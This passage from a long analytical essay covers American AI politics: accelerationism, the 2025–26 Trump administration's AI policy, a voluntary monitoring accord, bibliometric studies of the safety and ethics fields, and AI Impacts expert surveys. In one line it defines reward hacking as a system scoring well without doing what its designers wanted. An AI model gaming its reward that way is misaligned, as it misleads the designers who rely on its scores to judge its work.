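One can accept all of this and still weigh it against the risk of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that faster AI would save ten million lives a year. With eight billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than were lost to it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. Andreessen offers no estimate to use in this calculation. He could reply that a delay wouldn't reduce the risk, or that there is no risk to reduce, which brings the argument back to how likely uncontrollable AI is. If companies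 receive only a small part of the benefits of their inventions, as Nordhaus's figure implies, they may also pay for only a small part of the damage, and then the market won't make them careful enough.

Andreessen also argues that comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others, guarantees high employment whatever the technology. The principle suggests that people will have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee them a living wage. If companies can run more copies of a machine cheaply, nobody will pay a person much more than the machine costs for the same work.

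The second argument is that if AI determines which country is militarily strongest, a slowdown that China doesn't match could give a dictatorship a permanent advantage. Andreessen wrote that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. David Sacks, an investor and co-host of the *All-In* podcast who became Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, helped turn that idea into policy. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes his premise as moving fast, removing regulation and treating China as the overriding threat.

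But a country wins the race only if it can control what it builds, and a misaligned system built in California would endanger Americans as much as one built in Beijing. The argument therefore works best against a unilateral slowdown and is much weaker against a verified agreement that also binds China, which MIRI and many company employees want. The administration has also applied its own premise unevenly. Woodhouse points out in *The MAGA Crackup Is Here* that Trump cancelled Biden's new limits on selling advanced chips to China before they took effect. Supporters of such sales answer that it is better for China to depend on American chips than to perfect its own.

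The third argument is about *regulatory capture*, in which established companies shape rules to keep out competitors. Complying with a law has fixed costs, so a legal bill that OpenAI would barely notice could ruin a start-up. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Sacks said it smacked of regulatory capture. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also quotes him telling companies that feared their own models to slow down without asking "anyone else's permission". He thought these companies wanted to avoid product liability for a damaging cyberattack.

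Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on how legislators write it. California's SB 1047 would have covered only the most expensive models, so few start-ups would have had to comply. A company can also profit from a rule that the public needs. Trump's version of the complaint undermines Sacks's. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", but if the rules would bankrupt Anthropic and OpenAI, they can hardly be seeking them to protect their market share.

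### Buterin's third position

Six weeks after the manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to Andreessen. Buterin also wants faster progress, but he cares about which technologies arrive first. He calls his position d/acc, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

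Buterin argues that some inventions make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them, and that society can deliberately speed up the second kind. Better vaccines and air filters make a pandemic less dangerous whoever starts it. More secure software makes hacking harder, whether the hacker is a criminal, a government or an AI agent. He doubts that companies seeking profit will produce enough protective inventions by themselves.

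In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin used geography to explain the political case for defensive technology. He said that seas, mountains and rivers protect small communities, which can then safely trade and tolerate strangers, while open steppe favors whoever conquers first. Defensive technology could make the whole world more like the mountains. It would also make people less dependent on a central authority strong enough to stop every dangerous project, which could become a tyranny. Buterin shares the safety community's concern with catastrophe and the accelerationists' distrust of central control.

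His distinction is hard to apply to AI itself. Anthropic's Mythos model is good at finding software flaws, which defenders can repair and attackers can exploit. Defenders benefit most if they get the model first, but that requires temporarily restricting access, which conflicts with d/acc's aim of spreading power. The approach also works better against misuse than against misalignment, because nobody knows what would count as an adequate defence against a superintelligence.

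A start-up programme has adopted the related name def/acc. Accelerationism without the "d" became the "Tech Right", but d/acc does not obviously belong to any political group. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) maps the groups in American AI politics, and none of them corresponds to d/acc.

### A label, an opponent and a party

Accelerationism would be a political identity, rather than just an opinion about policy, if its supporters named themselves, defined themselves against an opponent and sided with a party. They might then also judge a warning by who gives it. The evidence is stronger for some of these points than for others.

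The name "e/acc" caught on quickly and then faded. In 2023 Andreessen put it in his Twitter handle, as 404 Media noted, and adopted the movement's contrast between accelerationists and "decels". So many people added variants to their profiles that one user, quoted by Studio Dirt, called the labels "pronouns for tech people". Most names for the group now come from outsiders. Gage uses "Tech Right", Basu writes of an "accelerationist" doctrine, and a campaign spending tracker uses "pro-innovation".

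Opposition to AI safety has lasted much longer. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation with Andreessen, Jezos describes how the founders met. They began by mocking effective altruists and AI safety, and "bonded over that". In August 2025 Sacks declared that the "doomer" forecasts had been wrong, because several companies had models of similar ability and none had gained an unreachable lead. Later evidence could support or weaken that factual argument. Two months later he attacked Anthropic's motives, accusing the company of using fear to capture regulators.

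By late 2025 effective altruism had also become a target in electoral politics. The super PAC Leading the Future was campaigning against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety law. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reports that its spokesman portrayed Bores as acting for effective altruism. Bores replied that they seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".

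Accelerationism took on a party affiliation only after it had become political. Andreessen's manifesto calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and says its followers include people on the left and right. Meyer (2023) disputed the first claim in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, but the movement's politics were not yet Republican. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Schumer, a Democrat, was listening to Andreessen, who was about to be a star guest at one of Schumer's AI forums.

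In July 2024 Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Trump. According to the article on the manifesto in Kris Yotam's wiki, which cites the New York Times, Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires led Andreessen to change sides. Andreessen had published his views on AI months earlier, so he did not adopt them to please a party, but the endorsement linked a view about AI to a view about who should be president.

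Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He also made the capture argument that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask who benefits. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which proposed fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and support for open models. But the plan also called for government tests of frontier models for national security risks and for research on understanding and controlling AI, which safety researchers had wanted for years.

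In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on such laws. A president can't repeal state laws, so Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. Republicans were already divided on this. Weigel quotes Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who said Trump's AI policy was unpopular because Sacks represented Big Tech, whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base".

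The policy kept the movement's dislike of restraint but had a different purpose.

| | e/acc notes, 2022 | Andreessen's manifesto, 2023 | Trump administration, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should grow | Intelligence, human or not | Material abundance for people | American wealth and power |
| Main danger | Central control | Stagnation | Losing to China |
| Role of the state | Let markets adapt | Few rules, but strong democracies | Cut rules, help build data centres, control some exports |
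| Opponent | Effective altruists who oppose general AI | Ideas including "existential risk" and "tech ethics" | "Doomers", Democrats and, at times, Anthropic |

### The strains of 2026

Mythos was the first serious test of Sacks's approach, according to Basu. In May 2026 the White House was so worried about the model's abilities that it considered a 90-day review of frontier models before release. Sacks had left his post in March but still had direct access to the president. He and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI and that the delay could help China catch up. In the order he signed on 2 June, Trump asked companies for early access of up to 30 days and specified that the order did not create a licensing requirement.

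Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the ban on 30 June. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes these weeks as a collision between two narratives. In one, AI might escape human control, so countries should cooperate to restrain it. In the other, nations are racing to develop AI, so America should move as fast as it can.

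The race narrative also justified restrictions, since a government that regards AI as a strategic weapon has reason to inspect it and decide who may use it. Andreessen had named statism and central planning as enemies, yet an administration he supported had just taken two products off the market. Sacks defended the administration, and Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes him saying "the ball is in Anthropic's court". In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. More than 100 companies signed it, so much of the industry felt it had to argue against restrictions even under a friendly president.

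In September the strain spread to the movement's most famous allies, when Amodei's call for a slowdown won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who had held a formal role in Trump's administration. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter and had warned about AI long before that, so his support was less of a change than it seemed. It shows that a prominent Trump supporter could decline to accept all of accelerationism, though other conservatives disliked the combination. A column in Townhall called Musk "Trumpy" and suggested that he, too, wanted regulatory capture.

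Trump responded on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) also reports that he alleged a plot against AI that pleased only China. Altman had already said that competitive pressure on America should not "justify recklessness". Trump blamed the "Radical Left" for the alleged hoax, although the loudest warnings that week came from the heads of AI companies. Vance called the executives' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026). The Czech daily Hospodářské noviny, in *AI je novou frontou kulturní války*, reports that Trump used words like "traitors" and concludes that AI has become another front in the culture war.

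However, The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* describes a continuing conflict between officials who wanted stronger safety measures and those who feared such measures would stifle innovation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gave something to both groups. Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Each company promised four layers of control:

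1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Safety researchers had been asking for much of this. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the voluntary accord names no common auditor or testing method. The text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. On the same day, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI and ordered the government to call it "Super Intelligence" instead. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns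 day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that companies were already taking responsibility. Both backed the accord without agreeing on what should follow, so it is evidence of joint action but little evidence of what its supporters believe.

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Four days later Sacks predicted on his podcast that they would create a federal AI department, require its approval for frontier models and end up with a surveillance and censorship state "turbocharged by superintelligence". He compared this with government pressure on social media companies during the COVID-19 pandemic. But Republicans were considering strong powers too. Before the election their Senate leader, John Thune, and his colleague Ted Cruz had been negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill to let the government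 block unsafe models, with a right of appeal to the courts.

### Identity or interest

A simpler explanation for most of this is that a group of businesses wanted low taxes and few rules and found a president who offered both. Huang sells chips to companies that would buy fewer of them in a slowdown. Venture capitalists own stakes in start-ups that would have to comply with new laws. Trump also benefits, because AI investment supports the economy and the stock market. Basu calls the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley a "marriage of convenience". Leading the Future has separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans, which fits a lobby better than a partisan movement.

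Events after the election also fit the view that the technology industry's support for Trump was more a bet than an identity, since people abandon a bad bet more easily. The Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026), found that some technology leaders were planning "a dramatic shift in strategy". *The Blue Tsunami Is a Victory for Democracy*, from the venture capital newsletter Newcomer, called the industry's bet on Trump a foolish gamble.

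But financial interest can explain almost any position in this debate. Sacks says the companies that want regulation are protecting their profits, and his critics say the same of the investors who oppose it. If profit explains both positions, it can't predict which side a company will take. Personal motives are no easier to establish. Woodhouse thinks Sacks stands to make billions from AI but mainly wants to play a heroic part in history. That is a guess, and *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that executives at Sacks's investment firm are directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group that supports Trump's AI agenda.

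Cases where doctrine, business interests and party loyalty conflict, such as the June ban, are more useful to examine. Sacks took the administration's side, although a believer in free markets should have objected to the ban and most AI companies had reason to fear the precedent. He may have thought the security concern was real, but his choice fits political loyalty better than it fits e/acc or the interests of the industry as a whole. His warning about censorship also suggests political loyalty, since it tied AI safety to a grievance that many Republicans already had.

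There is therefore good evidence that accelerationism has become a political identity for a small network of investors, podcasters and officials. The evidence is weak for the companies around them, whose leaders signed the accord and may soon be courting Democrats, and weaker still for Republicans in general, many of whom never accepted the package. A small network can still change how other people interpret warnings about AI. In September, Basu found that staff inside the AI laboratories feared that anyone who spoke about catastrophic risk would sound like an opponent of Trump.

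## Publication and co-authorship data on safety and ethics research

Most safety and ethics researchers never write manifestos or give official speeches, but they do publish papers, which show who they worked with and whose arguments they thought worth answering. Two teams have used these records to measure the gap between the fields. Neither looked for accelerationists, so the results cover only safety and ethics, two of the three camps.

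### Who writes with whom

To study co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller (2025, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*) collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 meetings of twelve conferences. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three, which include FAccT and AIES, specialise in ethics or safety.

A keyword search reduced the collection to the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" (a system scoring well without doing what its designers wanted), or one of 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, then screened the titles and abstracts and discarded papers whose main contribution was in neither field, which left 6,442.

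Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label papers and authors. A paper's score is the share of its matching terms that come from the safety list, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 are "pure" safety, papers that score 0 are "pure" ethics, and the rest are "mixed". Authors are labelled in the same way, based on all their papers together. Roytburg and Miller removed authors with only one paper because including them would have made the network too sparse to analyse. This left 4,564 of the original 20,690 authors.

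Homophily, the share of links that fall within a field, was 83.1 percent in a network linking authors who have written a paper together and 71.2 percent in a network linking papers that share an author.

### What chance would produce

As a hypothetical example of how to read these figures, suppose four safety researchers and three ethics researchers have ten ties among them. Five are between safety researchers, three are between ethics researchers, and two are between the fields. Eight of the ten ties are within a field, so homophily is 80 percent.

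That figure needs a benchmark, because people who chose co-authors without regard to field would still often pick someone from their own. The ten ties have twenty ends. Twelve of the ends belong to safety researchers and eight to ethics researchers. Suppose that chance alone decided who was at each end of a tie, with a probability of 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for ethics. The share of ties inside a field would then be

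0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

So the comparison is between 80 percent and 52 percent. Roytburg and Miller's percentages for each field allow the same calculation for the real networks. Among authors, there are about 2.8 ties inside safety and 2.1 inside ethics for every tie between the fields.

| Network | Ties inside one field | Share under random mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 52% |
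| Authors | 83.1% | about 51% |
| Papers | 71.2% | about 52% |

Roytburg and Miller also tested whether chance could explain the separation. They shuffled the safety and ethics labels 1,000 times over the same network, and they rewired the ties at random while keeping each author's number of ties. Both methods very rarely produced homophily as high as in the real network.

It is hard to tell whether homophily of 83.1 percent is unusually high without the same measure for another pair of neighbouring fields. Heart specialists also write mostly with each other, and nobody takes this as evidence of conflict with cancer researchers. The figure could reflect either a schism or an ordinary division of labour.

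### The authors in the middle

The published percentages are consistent with each other only if the count excludes every tie to a mixed author. If the invented network had an eighth researcher who had published in both fields and had two co-authors in each, she would be labelled "mixed". Her four ties would be excluded, and homophily would still be 80 percent. If they were included, only eight of fourteen ties, or 57 percent, would join two people with the same pure label.

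In the real network, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51 percent) are mixed. Roytburg and Miller write that over 80 percent of collaborations happen within either safety or ethics, but this figure covers only collaborations among people whose papers have never matched a term from the other list. It therefore excludes the researchers most likely to have crossed between the fields.

Counting all 2,328 as bridges would be just as wrong, because the mixed label is easy to acquire. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "human feedback", and the ethics list includes "transparency" and "deepfakes". An ethics researcher who describes the validation of a survey can be labelled mixed without any contact with safety researchers.

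Roytburg and Miller tested the keyword search on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand. It found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but it also wrongly matched 41 percent of papers outside safety and 56 percent of papers outside ethics. They used the language model to remove these false matches, and on a sample of 120 papers its decisions matched those of each of two human raters more than 90 percent of the time. The model only determined which papers stayed in the dataset, and their labels still came from the keywords.

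The collection also leaves out preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of peer review. Roytburg and Miller had good reason to exclude them, since many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice. But safety researchers publish much of their work only as preprints and blog posts, so the safety half of the network over-represents people who submit to academic conferences. Those researchers may have the most opportunity to meet ethics researchers.

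The most serious limitation for judging convergence is that the network combines all six years. The pooled figure of 83.1 percent is compatible with a fall from 90 percent, which would mean that working ties were converging, or a rise from 75 percent, which would mean that they were becoming more divided. Separate networks for 2020 to 2022 and for 2023 to 2025 would be a simple way to find out.

### Does the link depend on a few people?

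Roytburg and Miller (2026) also claim that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of all bridging connections, and the claim is still in the abstract published in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026. However, the table behind it ranks authors, not papers. A bridge is the shortest chain of co-authors between a safety author and an ethics author. The 5 percent of authors with the most co-authorship ties lie on 88.1 percent of these chains.

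When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the top 5 percent of authors still lay on 86.4 percent of the routes between the two groups. Nearly all of the concentration would therefore exist even if the labels were meaningless, so it is little evidence that ties between the fields are unusually fragile. A few people write with very many others, and most routes between any two groups go through them. Safety research seems to have the same structure internally. Doctoral students in the social sciences mapped the co-authors of 200 well-known safety papers and found that fewer than a tenth of the authors had several affiliations, but this group made up over 60 percent of the most central quarter. The students had picked the papers by hand, and several safety researchers told them that 200 was too few.

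In Roytburg and Miller's table, the share of routes through the top 5 percent fell from 88.1 to 50.8 percent after they removed 200 of the best-connected authors. It fell slightly more with shuffled labels, from 86.4 to 47.5 percent, and much more with rewired ties, from 77.0 to 18.3 percent. These figures are at odds with their claim that removing the best-connected authors breaks the bridges much faster in the real network than in the randomised ones.

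Removing the 400 authors with the most ties raised homophily from 83.1 to 90.7 percent, so these authors supplied more than their share of the ties between the fields. This result is better evidence that the link depends on a few people.

The distances between authors suggest a narrower gap than homophily does. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5 percent under shuffled labels. The figure is 23.6 percent for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics researcher is slightly less likely to reach another ethics researcher in five steps than to reach a safety researcher. Ethics research looks more like several small groups than one solid block, which fits the wide range of subjects it covers. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the within-field average is one percentage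 point and no longer statistically significant.

Co-authors don't necessarily agree about AI risk. In 2023 Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts among the accelerationists, and David Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, published a paper together on a method for training neural networks, which they could write without agreeing about human extinction.

### What papers say about the other field

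Researchers can also read and respond to the other field's work without co-authoring papers with anyone in that field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such engagement in 3,555 papers that they had gathered by July 2025. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the complete output of FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety research has no comparable conference, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the publications, including preprints, of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They classified each paper by its source, which avoids the problems with classifying by keyword.

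They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. *Engagement* is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. *Integration* is how far it combines both fields' concerns in one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, so the two scales together give four modes. They excluded nineteen papers that had no full text online.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
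|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Only 163 papers fall outside the first row: 72 in coexistence, 59 in bridging and 32 in confrontation. In a typical coexistence paper, researchers consulted the public to decide how a language model should behave. They used methods from both fields but barely addressed the safety community's main worries. As an example of bridging, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2021 proposal that the two sides cooperate on selected policies while keeping their separate views. In one confrontation paper, an ethics author dismisses worries about loss of control as "an extremely premature set of concerns".

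The word "disengagement" is stronger than the scores support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but they assign a paper to this mode whenever both its scores are low. Their safety collection includes an article on learning rates in reinforcement learning, a method that trains systems through rewards. This article is hardly a refusal to debate ethics researchers, since its topic raises nothing to debate with them. Much of the 95.4 percent is probably specialised work of this kind. A better denominator would be the papers on questions that both fields dispute, such as how to rank risks, but nobody has counted those.

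About 25 percent of ethics papers and 40 percent of safety papers refer to the other field, mostly in passing. Among ethics papers that mention safety, 5.5 percent are confrontational, compared with 0.9 percent of safety papers that mention ethics. This supports Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to step back came mostly from ethics researchers. But these percentages represent only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers from more than seven years, and people who wouldn't insult another field in a peer-reviewed article may do so online.

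Among the few papers with high engagement, about 31 percent of both the bridging and the confronting ones deal with moral reasoning and people's values, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged papers. Some authors use a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, to ask whose values the model should follow, while others deny that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. Hardly anyone connects the fields through engineering. A fifth of the disengaged papers are about making systems robust against unusual inputs or attacks, but none of the bridging or confronting papers are.

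Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, to classify the attitudes expressed in these 163 papers towards particular risks and remedies. Of these attitudes, 71 percent were favourable, 26 percent qualified, and just over 1 percent opposed. So even in the confronting papers, authors seem to reject the other field's priorities more often than they deny that a given harm exists. But nobody checked this last analysis against human judgement.

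### How far to trust the classifier

Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, assigned the engagement and integration scores. It received each paper's title, abstract and full text, and a description of every score. Under its instructions, a shared topic didn't count as engagement, so an ethics paper about alignment was to get the lowest score unless it discussed the safety field itself. The model had to support its scores with a short explanation and, where possible, quotations from the paper.

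Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes, and 100 random papers from the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa is useful here because raters can agree very often by chance. If two people each pick 90 percent of papers at random and call them disengaged, they will agree on 82 percent. If they actually agree on 91 percent, kappa is 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100.

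Agreement was modest at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's explanation wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own score if the explanation convinced them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. They describe this as an independent human verification, but the revised scores were not independent because the researchers had read the model's arguments. The initial figures better indicate how reliably someone outside the project would reproduce the scores.

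The small sample of disengaged papers adds more uncertainty. If one in fifty of the papers the model classified as disengaged belonged in another mode, about 67 papers would be misclassified, but a random sample of 100 would contain only about two of them. Correcting the error would leave the share of disengaged papers above 93 percent but raise the number of papers in the other three modes by 40 percent. The finding that few authors engage with the other field is therefore much more certain than any comparison among those who do.

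Like the co-authorship study, these counts combine all years. Both of the bridging papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh single out for directly addressing the divide appeared before ChatGPT. This evidence shows that bridging was already possible, but not that it has become more common.

### The two literatures are becoming more alike

In the supplement to their paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare the titles and abstracts of the two collections year by year. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. One can treat each list as an arrow and calculate the cosine of the angle between two of them, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

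Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first for attention to social harm and the second for attention to a system's goals. An ethics paper has (3, 1) and a safety paper has (1, 3). Their cosine is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) ÷ (√10 × √10) = 0.6. If a later safety paper has (2, 3), its cosine with the same ethics paper is 9 ÷ (√13 × √10), or about 0.79. The later safety paper is closer to the ethics paper, although only the safety numbers have changed.

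The average similarity between the safety and ethics collections has increased over the years because newer safety papers are closer to the average ethics paper than older ones were. Ethics papers have not moved towards the average safety paper in the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the direction of the change but do not discuss its size, and they used the comparison mainly to prepare for other work.

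They call this a possible "semantic convergence" and warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. The one-sided movement counts somewhat against that explanation, since ethics researchers have the same tools. A more ordinary possibility is that the two groups began studying the same systems. In 2018 a safety researcher might have written about a simulated robot exploring a maze, and an ethics researcher about software that decides who gets bail. A few years later both could be studying the same chatbot, and their abstracts would share many words even if their opinions had not changed.

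Embeddings mostly capture topic and style and are poor at detecting disagreement. A paper arguing that advanced AI threatens human survival and a reply arguing that it doesn't would get a high similarity score. The fields' vocabulary also overlaps by accident, since "alignment" can mean agreement with human values in one paper and the direction of a mathematical gradient in another. The rise in similarity is therefore evidence that safety researchers increasingly write about the same topics as ethics researchers. It fits the safety community's turn to governance and to people's abuse of power, but it is little help in judging whether the camps' beliefs have moved closer.

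### Why researchers stay apart

Teams can work on overlapping topics and still remain separate, and interviews help explain how. In a study from August 2026, Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers and surveyed 93. The study was about research with human participants, so the divide came up incidentally, and people who agreed to be interviewed were probably already open to such research.

Strong disagreement about the risks doesn't seem to be what keeps these researchers apart. The survey asked respondents to rate four dangers, including human extinction and biased decisions. On average, they rated both as high risks and biased decisions as more imminent. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least, yet their severity ratings were similar to those of sociotechnical and governance researchers. Governance researchers did think the dangers were closer. With only 25 to 32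 people in each group, the survey could have missed a moderate difference, and people at a shared conference may agree more than most.

Several interviewees thought the fields shared goals and differed in methods, but researchers lacked a way to make contact with the other field. One philosopher said it was not easy to connect experts in human-centred AI with people interested in it, and another researcher thought social scientists should approach the safety community instead of waiting for an invitation.

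Junior researchers depend on their supervisors, who may not want them to cross over. One doctoral student described a supervisor interested only in better test scores and general AI, and said the solution was to include the important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another worked on theory and avoided studies with human participants because colleagues might think she was there to do "'woman' research".

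Cost also discourages collaboration between the two fields. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. A technical researcher who wants to work with social scientists may therefore have to accept a slower and much more expensive project, whatever they think of the other field.

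New institutions have not yet done much to reduce the separation between safety and ethics research. Roytburg and Miller praise IASEAI for bringing the two together, but note that even its call for papers tends to put them in separate tracks. Some of Bo and colleagues' interviewees were also glad that the conference exists. One said that it still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year".

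## Surveys and structured debates among experts

Researchers rarely state in papers on robustness or fairness how likely they think a catastrophe is, so finding out requires asking them. AI Impacts, the research project led by Katja Grace, has put nearly the same questions to AI researchers four times, twice before ChatGPT and twice since. The latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the respondents had answered in December 2024.

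Most of these respondents publish on machine learning and belong to none of the three camps. In 2023, only about 10 percent said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The surveys are therefore better evidence about the wider field, which all three camps want to persuade, than about the camps.

### Earlier dates and a somewhat higher risk

AI Impacts asks respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, a milestone it calls high-level machine intelligence. Some respondents name a year for a given probability, and others give a probability for a given year. AI Impacts combines the answers into one forecast, assuming science continues without major disruption.

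| Survey | Respondents | Where they had published | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Two conferences | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | Two conferences | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Six conferences and journals | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | Six conferences and journals | 2042 | 18 |

The date from the 2022 survey comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives that earlier date as 2060. The 2042 date comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the newest survey.

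The expected year hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so AI was advancing about as fast as researchers had expected. It then became twelve or thirteen years earlier between the last survey before ChatGPT and the first one after it. Some of that change may come from the new respondents, because AI Impacts began inviting people from four more venues in 2023. The move from 2047 to 2042 is a cleaner comparison because both surveys used the same venues.

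The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. A machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every job, yet in 2024 the date for every job was 56 years later than the date for every task, and AI Impacts does not know why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, counts such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. But both dates moved earlier in both surveys after ChatGPT, so the direction of the change is more credible than either date.

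The answers on extinction changed later. In 2016 and 2022 the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In 2023 AI Impacts used four versions of the question, and the median was 5 percent on three and 10 percent on the other. On one version, which asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, when the mean was 18.3 percent.

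The doubling of the median could reflect quite a small change in opinion, because people favor round numbers. Suppose that 52 of 100 researchers answer 5 percent or less and the other 48 answer 10 percent or more. The median is 5 percent, but it becomes 10 percent if four of them change their answer from 5 to 10. In 2023, between a third and a half of respondents gave 10 percent or more, depending on the version, and in 2024, 51 percent did across three versions combined.

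The question also covers permanent loss of human power. Someone who expects the mild form of gradual disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but no longer direct events, could count that as such a loss and give a high number without expecting AI to kill anyone.

### Who answers

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 percent. It kept 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The response rate had been 15 percent in 2023. One reader of AI Impacts' forum post on the 2023 results thought that rate was too low to trust, because the reader suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had never opened the survey.

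AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that fear of extinction drew people to the survey. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not tell that they would be asked about extinction. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, who were unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of extinction. Their median answer on extinction was also 5 percent.

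The last check is the most convincing, because it rules out the idea that safety advocates produced the headline figure. People who find the subject silly may still have stayed away, which would raise the figure. AI Impacts knows of a few who did, and a tiny informal poll suggested they might be as many as a tenth of those who decline, though AI Impacts thinks this unlikely. Other gaps in the sample lower the figure. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did expected advanced AI sooner and gave higher estimates of risk.

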